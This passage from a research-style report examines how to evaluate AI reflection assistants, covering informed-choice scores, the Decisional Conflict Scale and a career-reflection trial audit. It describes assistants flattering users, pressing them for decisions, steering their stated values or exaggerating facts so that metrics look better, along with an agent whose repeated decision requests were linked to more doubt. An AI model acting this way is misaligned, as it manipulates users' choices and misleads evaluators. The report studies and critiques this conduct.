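| Attitude counts as positive if it is | Anna (23) | Carol (21) |
|---|---|---|
| above 16, the midpoint | informed choice | informed choice |
| above 22 | informed choice | not informed |
| above 24 | not informed | not informed |

The figure of 22 was the median in the original sample. As Ghanouni and colleagues note, a median only shows where someone stands relative to the other participants. If nearly everyone likes a test, about half of the people who like it will score at or below the median and be labeled "negative".

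Later studies have used different cutoffs for a positive attitude. *The effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, a trial protocol, requires 20 on a scale from 5 to 25, which is three-quarters of the way up, like the original 22. *Parents' views on accepting, declining, and expanding newborn bloodspot screening* uses 6 on a scale from 2 to 10, which is halfway. Carol is 71% of the way up her scale, so her lukewarm approval would count as negative by the first standard and positive by the second. A Norwegian version, *Translation and adaptation of the multidimensional measure of informed choice*, adds a neutral category and leaves the people in it out of the calculation. This avoids counting lukewarm approval like Carol's as negative, but a reflection aid is largely for people who are torn, and an evaluator who left them out would lose many of the most important users.

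The knowledge cut-off can matter even more. Ghanouni and colleagues describe a survey in which women invited to their first mammogram answered 13 knowledge questions. When the researchers required 8 correct answers, 88% of the women counted as having made an informed choice, but when they required all 13, only 19% did. *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening* acknowledges that there is no absolute standard of good knowledge and calls its own cut-off pragmatic.

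Some evidence suggests that the questionnaires measure what they should. *Development of a measure of informed choice* compared a simplified version with interviews. Women whom the interviewers judged to have good knowledge averaged 6.8 on the knowledge scale, against 3.2 for the others, and attitude scores also differed in the expected direction. The simplified and standard versions classified similar proportions as making informed choices (54% and 51%), but the study was too small to rule out a gap of 19 percentage points.

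The congruence half of the index is weaker because nearly everyone passes it. In *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test*, which used a version that also measures deliberation, 99.2% of women chose in line with their attitude, so a decision aid could have raised congruence by at most 0.8 percentage points. Only 75.3% made an informed choice overall, and almost all of the rest fell short on knowledge or deliberation.

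Agreement is so high partly because the attitude questions are about whether a test is desirable, which is close to asking whether someone wants it. In *Impact of informed-choice invitations on diabetes screening knowledge, attitude and intentions*, Mann, Kellar and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of .64 between attitude to screening and intention to attend, and of .01 between knowledge and attitude. If Ruth's evaluator asked her whether moving was a good thing and then whether she was going to move, her answers would almost certainly agree. Questions about what she wants from her life would be a harder test. *Measuring Decision Quality* (Informed Medical Decisions Foundation, 2013) describes surveys of this sort for medical decisions, which pair a knowledge test with questions about the patient's goals.

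Some versions of the MMIC don't compare the choice with the patient's values. Sepucha and colleagues found trials that counted a choice as informed if the patient passed the knowledge test, felt clear about her values and could name the treatment she wanted. An assistant could make Ruth feel clear by flattering her, and get her to name an option by pressing her to decide. If she could also recite a few facts, she would pass whether or not her choice matched her values.

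### What researchers measure in practice

*Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, March 2026) examined how widespread these problems are. It is an umbrella review (a review of reviews) covering 16 systematic reviews, which together drew on at least 456 separate studies of informed choice and related ideas such as informed consent and decision quality.

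The reviews all defined the same idea differently. Most definitions of informed choice and decision quality included congruence with values, but researchers seldom measured it. In a review of 86 trials, 60 measured knowledge and 13 measured congruence. In a review of 36 studies of cancer screening, 27 measured knowledge and 1 measured congruence. Even studies of congruence rarely combined it with knowledge to report whether people had made an informed decision overall. In two reviews limited to such studies, 4% and 20% of the studies did so.

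Researchers also did little to show that their measures were valid. In two of the reviews, 6% to 16% of studies reported any evidence of validity, and 21% to 23% reported on reliability. Ten of the 16 reviews reported that researchers tended to invent a new measure rather than use an existing one, which makes results hard to compare.

Sprosen and colleagues rated ten of the reviews at high risk of bias, mostly because the reviewers hadn't assessed the quality of the studies they included. That weakens any conclusion about how well decision aids work, but it matters less for a count of what researchers measured. Medicine has no standard congruence score, so anyone evaluating an AI assistant has to define one and should preregister the questions, the formula and any cut-offs.

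### Exercises that raise congruence

Values clarification methods are the part of a decision aid that most resembles a reflection aid. They ask people, for example, to rate, rank or discuss what matters to them before they choose. Witteman and colleagues combined randomised trials of these methods. In the 11 trials that counted choices at odds with people's stated values, the methods reduced the share of such choices by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6).

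The clearest gains came from decision analysis, which works much like Ruth's table. People enter how much each feature matters, and the program shows them which option fits best. Witteman and colleagues caution that this advantage may reflect a similarity between the process and the outcome. If the program shows someone that staying best fits her ratings, the researcher then checks whether she chose to stay. She may have done so because she thought harder about her life or because she followed the program's recommendation.

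Many of the decisions in these trials were hypothetical. Some trials also didn't measure knowledge, so people's choices may have matched poorly informed values. Trials of open discussion, the method closest to a conversation with an AI, did not produce strong results, though the conversations were with people and often about end-of-life care.

Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, asked 282 people in the Netherlands who had, or had once had, a different cancer to imagine being diagnosed with early-stage lung cancer and choosing between surgery and a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy. Everyone read the same information. One group did nothing more, and another ranked six features of the treatments by importance. The third did a conjoint exercise, in which people judge whole packages of features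 and software works out from their answers how much each feature matters. This group compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, such as one with few side effects but less certainty of success and one with the reverse. The software then showed them which features mattered most to them, but didn't tell them which treatment fit.

How clear people felt about their values did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging 80.8 on a 100-point scale in the conjoint group, 84.7 in the ranking group and 81.6 in the information-only group. But the conjoint group more often preferred the treatment that their values predicted, with odds of a match about 2.4 times those of the information-only group and 1.9 times those of the ranking group.

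Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that congruence may have measured people's actual clarity better than their own reports did. That is possible, since people in all three groups already felt clear. Reading about the treatments may have made them think they knew what they wanted. If congruence was the better measure, evaluators shouldn't treat felt clarity as a substitute for it.

The congruence result is shaky, though, because Yılmaz and colleagues devised the measure after collecting the data and calculated it differently across the groups. For the ranking and information-only groups, they predicted the treatment from the feature a person ranked first, or second if survival came first. For the conjoint group, they used the feature the software had given the highest value. The different formulas could make congruence differ between the groups even if their choices matched their values equally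 well.

The timing differed too. The information-only group ranked the features after saying which treatment they preferred, so they could have adjusted their ranking to suit their answer. This would have raised their congruence and made the conjoint exercise look less effective than it was. The exercise itself creates a bias in the other direction. In every pair, the package on the left represented radiotherapy and the one on the right surgery, though neither was named. People had therefore compared something like the two treatments 12 times before the researchers asked which they preferred, so part of the match may come from people staying consistent with answers they gave a few minutes earlier.

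The conjoint group's preferences also differed from the others'. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, they averaged 5.0, against 6.3 for the information-only group. (One sentence in the results describes the shift as towards radiotherapy, but the lower average means it was towards surgery.) The exercise may have helped people notice that surgery offered more certainty, which many of them wanted. It may also have made certainty seem more important to them than before. The study measured their values only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

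A trial of an AI assistant can avoid some of these problems by giving every group the same values questionnaire at the same time. The questionnaire's wording should differ from any the assistant uses, and the assistant should not help collect the values or calculate the score.

### When the values move to fit the choice

Even in a well-run comparison, the assistant can change Ruth's values as well as her choice, a difficulty that Kanwal and Tran express in symbols. Suppose that before the conversation Ruth is leaning towards moving, although her weights favour staying by 7.0 to 5.3, which is a mismatch. A helpful assistant might ask what an ordinary Tuesday evening would be like in each city. Ruth realises how much she would miss her family and decides to stay, so her choice now fits her values.

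Now suppose the assistant asks her mostly about her career. By the end, she gives 25 points to her family, 45 to pay and 30 to interesting work. With these weights, moving scores 6.95 and staying scores 6.0. She moves, and her choice fits her values as well as it did in the first case. If the evaluator collects her values only at the end, they will give both conversations the same credit for turning a mismatch into a match.

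Stated values do shift in this way. Witteman and colleagues list several trials in which an exercise changed what people said was important but not what they intended to do. In one, women with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer discussed whether to have a genetic test. Afterwards they gave more importance to the test's limitations and risks and less to its benefits, but were just as likely to want it. In another, an exercise changed which feature of prostate screening men called most important, but not whether they planned to be screened. A congruence score could rise or fall in such trials without anyone choosing differently. Values can also shift without an assistant, as in the job-choice experiment by Simon and colleagues.

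The score can also fall when an aid has helped. Ghanouni and colleagues imagine a new leaflet that teaches women about the harms of breast screening. Women who read it understand the harms better and feel less positive about screening, but just as many attend. An index like the MMIC might show fewer informed choices, because more women now attend despite a negative attitude. Ghanouni and colleagues recommend reporting knowledge, attitudes and behaviour separately, which would show what had happened. A Danish trial, *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, kept these measures separate. It measured knowledge and attitudes before and after people used the aid, and took attendance from a national database.

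### Asking about values before and after

Measuring Ruth's values twice lets the evaluator score her choice against both sets of answers. In all three of the cases below, she starts out leaning towards moving while her weights favour staying:

| What happened in the conversation | Later weights favour | She chooses to | Fits earlier weights | Fits later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She changed her mind about the job | staying | stay | yes | yes |
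| The assistant shifted her weights | moving | move | no | yes |
| She rethought her weights for good reasons | moving | move | no | yes |

The evaluator can use the earlier weights to tell the first case from the second, which a single measurement wouldn't allow. If users' choices match only their later weights, the assistant has changed what people say they value, and the evaluator should find out how.

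Scoring against Ruth's earlier weights shouldn't penalise her for learning facts. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping those weights but using her updated ratings of the options. Suppose she learns during the conversation that the new employer would let her work from her home city half of each week. She raises her rating of the move for closeness to family from 2 to 6, which raises the move's score from 5.3 to 7.3, just ahead of staying. If she now moves, her choice fits the values she started with. The evaluator should check such facts where possible, because an assistant could also produce a match by exaggerating how often she could come home.

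The comparison group needs both measurements too. If people who filled in a written form shift their weights as much as people who used the assistant, the shift probably comes from making a decision and not from the AI.

Asking twice has drawbacks. Like any baseline questionnaire, the first one may prompt reflection. Ruth may also stick to the number she first gave her family in order to seem consistent. Witteman and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know whether measuring congruence biases people's decisions. Small errors also matter more when the evaluator compares two verdicts. If Ruth's other weights stay in proportion, her two options tie when her family gets about 34 points. Someone who gave 36 points on Monday and 32 on Friday would appear to have switched from values that favour staying to ones that favour moving, though she may just have filled in the form a little differently.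 Reporting the gap between the two options' scores avoids this, because it would show only a small change, from 0.2 points in favour of staying to 0.2 in favour of moving.

The larger problem is that the last two rows of the table have identical scores. In one, the assistant kept bringing the conversation back to salary until Ruth's family seemed less important. In the other, she realised that she had been giving her family 50 points out of guilt, and that her sister had for years been telling her to go. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to read the transcripts and ask Ruth why her weights changed.

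## Measuring decisional conflict and certainty

Whatever changed Ruth's weights, her certainty about what to do may also change during the conversation. Certainty is one of the easiest things to measure because an evaluator can ask her how sure she feels without recording her values or testing her knowledge. Medical researchers usually measure its opposite, decisional conflict, which is felt uncertainty about which option to take. If an assistant lowers Ruth's decisional conflict, it may have helped her think the offer through or persuaded her to stop thinking about it.

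### The Decisional Conflict Scale

The standard questionnaire is the Decisional Conflict Scale, which Annette O'Connor developed for health decisions. As O'Connor (1993), in *User Manual*, explains, people first say which option they prefer, or that they are unsure. They then rate 16 statements from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The evaluator adds up the ratings, divides by 16 and multiplies by 25 to get a total from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). Each of the five subscales gets a score from 0 to 100 in the same way. If Ruth filled in the scale before talking to the assistant, her answers might look like this:

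| Subscale | Example statement | Ruth's ratings | Subscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | "I know the benefits of each option" | 1, 2, 2 | 42 |
| Values clarity | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me" | 2, 2, 3 | 58 |
| Support | "I am choosing without pressure from others" | 1, 0, 2 | 25 |
| Uncertainty | "I feel sure about what to choose" | 3, 3, 4 | 83 |
| Effective decision | "I expect to stick with my decision" | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 50 |

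Her ratings add up to 33, so her total is 33 ÷ 16 × 25, or about 52.

O'Connor gives two thresholds for interpreting the total. People who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, and people who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about going ahead. Answering "agree" to every statement gives a score of 25, and answering "agree" to half and "neither agree nor disagree" to the other half gives 37.5. Evaluators should report how many people fall on each side of the thresholds, because an average can hide the split. *Decisional support needed when facing tough decisions* surveyed 34 parents of children with differences of sex development. Their average was 28, which suggests mild conflict, but 14 parents scored below 25 and 12 scored above 37.5.

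The scale is reliable. O'Connor reports that the correlation between people's scores on two occasions and Cronbach's alpha are both above 0.78. Alpha runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when answers to the different statements correlate more strongly. But all 16 statements are worded positively, so anyone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements will appear to have little conflict.

Some statements suit a reflection aid badly. "I have enough advice to make a choice" counts against an assistant like Reflecti-Mate, which deliberately gives no advice. If a chatbot pressed Ruth for an hour, she could still truthfully say that she is choosing without pressure from others, because she may not count a chatbot among the "others". Three statements mention "risks and side effects", a phrase that fits poorly with a decision like moving away from one's parents. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute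 (OHRI), which distributes the scale, lets people use it for free, but OHRI's *Decisional Conflict Scale* page forbids changes other than naming the decision. An evaluator who needs different wording would have to get permission and check the new version's reliability.

### The four-question version

Clinicians who have no time for 16 statements can use SURE, which has four yes-or-no questions. A clinician would ask Ruth whether she feels sure about the best choice, knows the benefits and risks of each option, is clear about which benefits and risks matter most to her, and has enough support and advice. Each "yes" earns a point, and a total of 3 or less indicates decisional conflict.

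O'Connor reports answers to these questions from 1,474 patients with conditions such as arthritis, back pain and cancer. Among those who scored 4, 96% had already chosen a treatment, compared with 66% of those who scored 3. Below 3, the score is a poor indicator of whether someone has decided. The proportions were 59% at a score of 2, 54% at 1 and 65% at 0, although only 20 people scored 0.

SURE is also less reliable than the full scale, partly because it has so few questions. Its alpha was 0.65 among these patients and 0.54 among 123 pregnant women in Quebec. It can help a clinician notice someone who needs more help, but it's too coarse for comparing two assistants. Two-thirds of the patients had the top score, so no assistant could have raised their scores.

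### What the scale is good for

O'Connor's case for the scale starts from the idea that some conflict comes from the decision itself, but people feel more torn if they lack information, don't know what matters most to them, or feel unsupported or pressured. An aid can help with these problems, and the subscores suggest which to address first. Ruth scores 58 for values clarity and 25 for support, so questions about what she wants would probably help her more than encouragement.

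Evidence suggests that the scores are meaningful. People who put off a decision score 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than people who make one. O'Connor also cites a master's thesis by Qiao Sun that combined earlier studies. It found that with each one-unit rise in conflict, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay, 5 times more likely to express regret and 3 times more likely to fail a knowledge test. A unit is presumably one step on the five-point version of the scale, or 25 points out of 100.

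The larger figures are less impressive than they look because the scale includes "I feel sure about what to choose" and "I expect to stick with my decision". We would expect people who disagree with these statements to delay or change their minds more often. The link with failed knowledge tests is more informative, because a test has correct answers, but that link is the weakest of the four. Conflict scores may help an evaluator find people who know too little, but they can't replace the knowledge test.

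Conflict also falls for reasons unrelated to the aid. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, average conflict scores fell from 57 to 10 among patients who had ordinary counselling, and from 43 to 9 among those who also had a decision aid. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was practically zero. If the researchers had studied only the second group, they could have credited the aid with the 34-point fall. Across studies, O'Connor reports effects of 0.4 to 1.2 standard deviations when researchers compare people before and after decision support, but only 0.2 to 0.3 when they compare one kind of support with another.

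The evaluator should measure decisional conflict both before and after people act on their decision. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors*, a study of cancer patients with long-term drip lines, found that patients with more decisional conflict also had more regret. But the patients filled in both questionnaires after the procedure, when doubts about a choice and regret over it are hard to tell apart.

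### Whether less conflict is better

In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) called reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" as a goal and proposed dropping it. Ten years later, the statistician Andrew Vickers made a related case in an essay on the burden of rational decision making. Misra-Hebert and Kattan (2017) published a comment on it. The main objection is that facing a hard choice properly can raise conflict. Suppose Ruth is fairly sure she will move, because she has thought only about the salary. The assistant asks who would drive her father to his hospital appointments, and she realises she has no answer. Her conflict score goes up because she now understands her decision better.

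O'Connor's account of conflict supports this objection. She expects more conflict when the stakes are high, when people must trade one value against another, and when they are likely to regret losing the good points of the option they reject. An aid can make someone notice these conditions, but it can't remove them. The SURE results show that being informed may do little to make people certain. Among patients with prostate cancer, 96% said they knew the benefits and risks and 90% were clear about which mattered most, but only 59% felt sure of the best choice. Among patients with hip arthritis, 80% felt sure. The two groups felt about equally well informed, so the cancer patients' doubts probably had more to do with the choice they faced than with a lack of information.

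Direct evidence that an aid can raise uncertainty is weaker. In the kidney study, patients with the decision aid scored 6.5 points higher on the uncertainty subscale after adjustment, although their total conflict was no different. But only 23 patients had the aid, and before adjustment they scored lower on uncertainty than patients without it.

Researchers disagree about whether decisional conflict is harmful. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, a review about people who decide on behalf of others, contrasts the traditional theory that conflict is always harmful with the view that it promotes proper deliberation. Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, take a middle position. They would judge a decision by whether it fits the person's values and by the person's health outcomes, and they treat feelings such as conflict as, at best,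 indicators of good judgment.

One reply to Nelson and Vickers is that only lasting conflict counts, so it doesn't matter if Ruth is more torn at the end of the session, as long as she has settled by the time she has to answer the employer. This is a sensible reason to measure conflict more than once, which would stop an evaluator from penalising an assistant for temporary conflict.

However, Vickers's objection applies to lasting conflict too. If moving would really mean that Ruth loses her evenings with her sister, that will still be true in six months. She might always deny that the decision was easy because she understood what she was giving up, while someone who never noticed the loss would feel no conflict. Lasting conflict is a bad sign when it comes from something she could have resolved, such as not knowing the rent, or when it stops her from deciding before the offer expires. The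 total score can't distinguish these kinds of conflict from conflict over a real loss that she clearly understands.

### How pressing for a decision lowers the score

People who settle on an option too early (premature closure) tend to have low conflict scores. Ten of the 16 statements are about knowing the options, having support or being clear and sure, and four more are about the decision the person has made. People who have just committed to an option have good reason to agree with most of these. The job-choice experiment by Simon and colleagues suggests that their values may also shift to fit the choice, so they may sincerely feel clear about what matters to them.

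Suppose one assistant presses Ruth until she says she will move, then praises her for being decisive. Another helps her find out about rents, train times and the employer's finances, and work out what she would miss, but leaves her undecided. Her scores might be:

| | Before | After being pressed | After careful reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 42 | 25 | 8 |
| Values clarity | 58 | 25 | 17 |
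| Support | 25 | 8 | 25 |
| Uncertainty | 83 | 33 | 83 |
| Effective decision | 50 | 25 | 44 |
| Total | 52 | 23 | 36 |

Only the first assistant gets her score below the threshold of 25. But the subscores show that the second assistant improved how informed she felt and how clear she was about her values, so an evaluator who had preregistered those two subscales as the main outcome would have favoured it. Both subscales still rely on her reports of how she feels, and a more persuasive version of the first assistant could make her feel just as well informed without telling her anything.

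Even the question before the 16 statements can put a little pressure on people who are torn. They must name the option they prefer or tick "unsure", then rate the statements with that option in mind. Someone who ticked "unsure" would struggle to say whether she was satisfied with her decision. A ten-item version of the scale leaves out the effective-decision subscale, so it suits undecided people better. But it is less precise because it allows only three answers ("yes", "unsure" or "no").

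### The career-reflection trial

The best evidence on how a conversational assistant affects certainty comes from the career trial whose transcripts Nepal and colleagues audited. Serena Soh and colleagues ran it twice in 2025, first with 165 students from universities and community colleges and then with a nationwide US sample matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 277 people they recruited for the second study, 224 completed it. Their average age was about 25.

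Soh and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the agent or to the journaling form. Both groups filled in brief daily surveys for four days, then spent four days on the career activities. They also answered longer questionnaires before the programme, after it and a month later. These measured career identity, including how firmly people had committed to a path, how much they felt it was their own, and how much they doubted it. Commitment and doubt are close to what the uncertainty and effective-decision subscales of the Decisional Conflict Scale cover, though the study did not use that scale.

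The daily surveys suggested that both versions of the programme worked. At the end of the second study, however, people who had used the agent were less settled than people who had used the form. Nepal and colleagues report the differences as standardised coefficients, written β, which express them in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Agent compared with journaling (β) |
|---|---|
| Exploring the chosen path in depth | −.08 |
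| Feeling that the commitment is one's own | −.07 |
| Making a career commitment | −.07 |
| Making a commitment in general | −.05 |
| Career doubt | +.04 |
| Career flexibility | +.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −.08 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +.13 |

All of these differences are small, and the first study, which had fewer participants, found no significant ones. The result for career doubt is more tentative because Soh and colleagues did not preregister it as an outcome. Still, there was little sign that replacing the form with a conversation helped people commit. Soh and colleagues suggested that people may feel more ownership of their reflections when they write alone than when they answer an agent, but they did not examine the conversations.

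### What happened in the conversations

Nepal and colleagues published their audit of those conversations in September 2026. It covered 185 people who had talked to the agent, but most of the analysis focused on the 122 in the second study. To test whether the agent had rambled and left people confused, the researchers rated how firmly participants worded their views about their careers, from 1 for a statement full of hedges to 5 for an unqualified intention, such as applying to a particular course in January.

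During the sessions, average certainty rose from 4.11 in participants' first turns to 4.32 in their last. Participants ended more certain than they began in 36% of sessions and less certain in 24%. A company that analysed only its own transcripts would have concluded that the agent helped people make up their minds, but the comparison with journaling showed the reverse by the end of the programme. Both results can be true, because people using the journaling form may also have become more certain. Nobody could rate their certainty turn by turn, but the short reflections that closed each activity contained similar amounts of hedging in both groups.

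Flattery was another possible explanation, since the agent often praised people and hardly ever challenged them. But the praise depended little on what people said. It followed about half of their turns whether they were exploring an idea, describing a bad day or typing a few words, though it rose to 67% after they committed to something. People who received more praise reported more doubt at the end, but they had also started with more doubt, and the link disappeared once Nepal and colleagues adjusted for that. They found no sign that heavy praise did more harm than light praise. Everyone received some praise, so the audit can't show how an agent that never praised people would have affected them.

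Asking people to decide did predict doubt. The agent asked each participant to settle on something about ten times over the four days, and 45% of these requests also contained praise, sometimes for one of the options. Participants answered 1,145 requests, and 175 of the answers weren't decisions. For instance, some participants combined the options or said they didn't know. The form would have accepted such an answer, but the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, and the average certainty of those commitments was 3.82, about half a point lower than that of other commitments. One in nine ended with the participant describing obstacles or frustration.

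Among the 107 people with complete data, the more often the agent asked someone to make a decision, the more career doubt they had at the end, after adjustment for earlier doubt, age and gender. Each additional standard deviation in requests was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt (β = .25, 95% confidence interval .14 to .36). The association remained when Nepal and colleagues adjusted for how long people spent and how much they wrote. When they left out the third day, which had the most requests, β fell to .13.

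There are reasons to be cautious about this result. It was the only one of 32 associations to survive a correction for multiple tests. Repeated requests alone had a weaker association (β = .12) that could easily be due to chance, so the finding depends more on the total number of requests than on the repeats. The student study found an association in the same direction, but it was inconclusive (β = .10), and nothing the agent did predicted how people felt a month later.

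Above all, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of requests. The agent asked again when people hesitated, so indecisive people received more requests and might have ended up doubtful anyway. Adjusting for their earlier doubt helps, but a questionnaire from the previous week might not capture how torn someone felt about a particular choice. Nepal and colleagues call decision pressure the best-supported explanation in their data, but not a proven cause. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to an agent that asks for each decision once or one that asks again whenever they hesitate.

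### A setback or an honest second look

Even if the agent left people less committed, it may not have harmed them. A 25-year-old may have reflected well if she arrives with a vague plan to become an accountant, realises she has never considered anything else and leaves unsure. The agent's users were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers, which was the largest difference in the table. The programme also required everyone to choose a single goal on the first day, though one participant would have liked to reflect on other jobs.

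Other results fit this account less well. People who were really reconsidering their plans should have examined them more closely, but the agent's users scored lower on exploring their chosen path in depth. They also finished with a weaker sense of purpose and a smaller improvement in daily mood. The agent rarely raised a difficulty that people hadn't mentioned themselves, so it gave them few new reasons to reconsider. Nepal and colleagues had also predicted that people whom the agent pressed more often would list more career options as still open. They didn't (β = .01), which suggests that the doubt associated with pressure was not a sign of broader thinking. Overall, the evidence leans towards a small setback, though counting options is a crude measure of how widely someone has thought.

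The trial would have been easier to interpret if it had recorded what people were unsure about. Soh and colleagues could have asked everyone to list the reasons for and against their plan, before and after the programme. If the agent's users had become less committed and could also name a drawback or an alternative they had missed before, their doubt would seem to have come from reflection. If they gave the same reasons as before with less conviction, it would seem more likely to have come from pressure.

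A trial of Ruth's assistant can do this by pairing each person's certainty with a knowledge test or a record of the reasons she considered:

| | Knows the key facts and has weighed the main considerations | Has missed important ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | Settled, with good grounds | Probable premature closure |
| Unsure | Facing a hard choice | Still needs help |

An assistant should get credit for moving people out of the right-hand column, even if they remain unsure. The pressing assistant would move Ruth from the bottom right to the top right, which would count as a success on the conflict scale but not in this table. The careful assistant would move her to the bottom left. The evaluator should compare how many people end up in each cell with and without the aid, and also publish the underlying scores, because the result will depend partly on the cut-offs.

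Measures of value clarity and measures of reasoning quality can favour different tools. Wen and Ma (2026), in *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, tested guided reflection with 111 Chinese university students. The AI version made students clearer about their values and made them feel more authentic and in control, whereas questionnaire prompts improved the quality of their reasoning. Without the reasoning measure, the AI version would have looked like the better aid.

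Asking Ruth why she is unsure would help show whether the assistant has more to do. If she says "I don't know whether the company is stable," she could find out with an afternoon's research, and the assistant should help her do that. If she says "I know what both lives would be like, and I want both," more information may never resolve the conflict. She might then reasonably ask the employer for another week, and a good assistant would accept that as an answer.

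## Measuring the quality of reasoning

A process measure scores how someone reasoned, rather than what they chose or how the choice turned out. When Ruth says that she knows what both lives would be like and wants both, an evaluator can ask how she reached that view. Process measures suit a reflection aid because two people can reason equally well and choose differently. They also give a result long before anyone knows how the move went.

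### Counting reasons and relating them

The simplest process measure is a count of the relevant reasons people can give for their own opinion and those that people with the opposite opinion might have. Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) used this measure in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, they asked people to write down why they liked or disliked each party and why others might feel differently.

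According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire*, each relevant reason earns one point, even if it is false, lacks evidence or conflicts with the person's other reasons. A reason is relevant if people treat it as plausible in public debate, so "I know some Republicans" earns no points. Ruth's job isn't a subject of public debate, so her evaluator needs another rule, such as counting any reason that could reasonably sway someone in her position.

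Integrative complexity is a score for how a person relates their reasons, regardless of how many they give. Researchers have applied it to the words of monarchs, revolutionaries and judges as well as to students' essays. *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992) gives a scale from 1 to 7 that combines differentiation (noticing distinct considerations or points of view) with integration (connecting them). A text scores 1 if it has neither, 3 if it has differentiation alone, and 5 if it also connects the considerations, for example by stating a trade-off. A 7 requires a general principle that explains how the connections work. Even scores are for texts that only hint at the next level.

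Suppose three people with Ruth's job offer write down which way they are leaning and why, and why someone in their position might choose differently:

- **Anil:** "I'm taking it. The pay is much better, the work is more interesting and I'd get my own office. Anyone who turned this down would just be scared."
- **Beth:** "I'm taking it because the pay is much better. Someone else might stay for their parents, or because all their friends are here."
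- **Chloe:** "I'm taking it because the pay would let me buy a flat. The price is seeing my parents once a month instead of twice a week, and if Dad got worse it wouldn't be worth it."

Anil gives three reasons for going: pay, interesting work and the office. His remark about being scared insults people who would stay but gives no reason for staying, so he gets no credit for the other side. His complexity score is 1 because all his reasons are for going. Beth gives one reason for going and two for staying. She accepts that both sides have merit but doesn't connect them, so she scores 3. Chloe's pay and flat count as one reason, and on a strict reading so do her parents and her father's health. But she scores 5 because she states what she would be giving up and when it would stop being worth it.

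| | Reasons for own view | Reasons for the other | Argument repertoire | Integrative complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Beth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Anil and Beth tie on the total although only Beth can see the other side, so an evaluator should report the two counts separately. Chloe has the lowest count but the highest complexity. A more generous coder would count her father's health as a separate reason and give her a 3 as well, so coders need a written rule for such cases.

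### Do the scores mean anything?

Scoring integrative complexity takes skill. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, treat coders as qualified once they reach 85% agreement with an expert, or a correlation of .85, usually after a workshop of up to two weeks. When people write twice about similar subjects, their scores correlate in the .80s to .90s, but this drops to the .40s to .70s when the subjects vary, so the score depends partly on what someone is thinking about. Time pressure, tiredness and distraction probably lower it, and written answers tend to score higher than spoken ones. If one group in a trial talks to a voice assistant and the other types into a form, everyone should give their reasons afterwards in the same way, either all in writing or all aloud.

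Suedfeld and colleagues also found that most answers to an early version of their test scored between 1 and 2. They now recommend giving people up to ten minutes per question. An evaluator who gives Ruth two minutes may find no difference between assistants.

Cappella and colleagues report that argument repertoire is reliable and present evidence that it measures opinion quality. People who give more reasons tend to know more about politics, follow the news more closely and talk about politics more often. They also tend to be better educated, so the count partly reflects schooling, but random assignment should balance schooling between groups.

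Discussion seems to increase the number of reasons people can give, known as their argument repertoire. *Citizens Deliberating Online* (Price, 2009) describes a project that invited 915 Americans to monthly online discussions during the 2000 campaign. Argument repertoire was the best predictor of who attended, so comparing attenders with non-attenders would have been misleading. After adjusting for earlier scores and each person's likelihood of attending, Price still found that those who took part gave more reasons than those who didn't. Their factual knowledge improved modestly at best. *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?* (Price, Cappella and Nir, 2002) reports a survey of 1,684 Americans in which people who encountered more disagreement could give more reasons, especially for views they rejected. A single survey can't show whether the disagreement caused this, because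 people who understand their opponents may be more willing to talk to them.

None of this shows that better-scored reasoning leads to better judgments. *Integrative and syntactic complexity's role in decision-making under uncertainty* (Castellón-Flores, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2025) linked higher complexity to better decisions in a betting task with some unknown odds. Forecasts can be checked against what later happened, and they allow a much larger test. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the written explanations for 55,463 forecasts of world events on 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying people likely to forecast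 badly than at identifying the very best.

Ruth's decision will never be proved right or wrong the way a forecast is, and a pattern that helps someone predict an election may not help her choose a city. If the result carries over at all, it supports comparing average scores between groups of users, but a correlation of .19 is far too weak to justify telling Ruth that she has reasoned badly.

### What the decision-dialogue studies measured

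Researchers who build reflection aids have mostly devised their own measures. For example, the Reflecti-Mate agent keeps a running count of a user's thoughts and elaborations to measure thought coverage, which is how widely and deeply the user has dealt with each kind of consideration (internal, external or experiential). If one kind's count is much lower than the others, the agent normally steers the conversation towards it.

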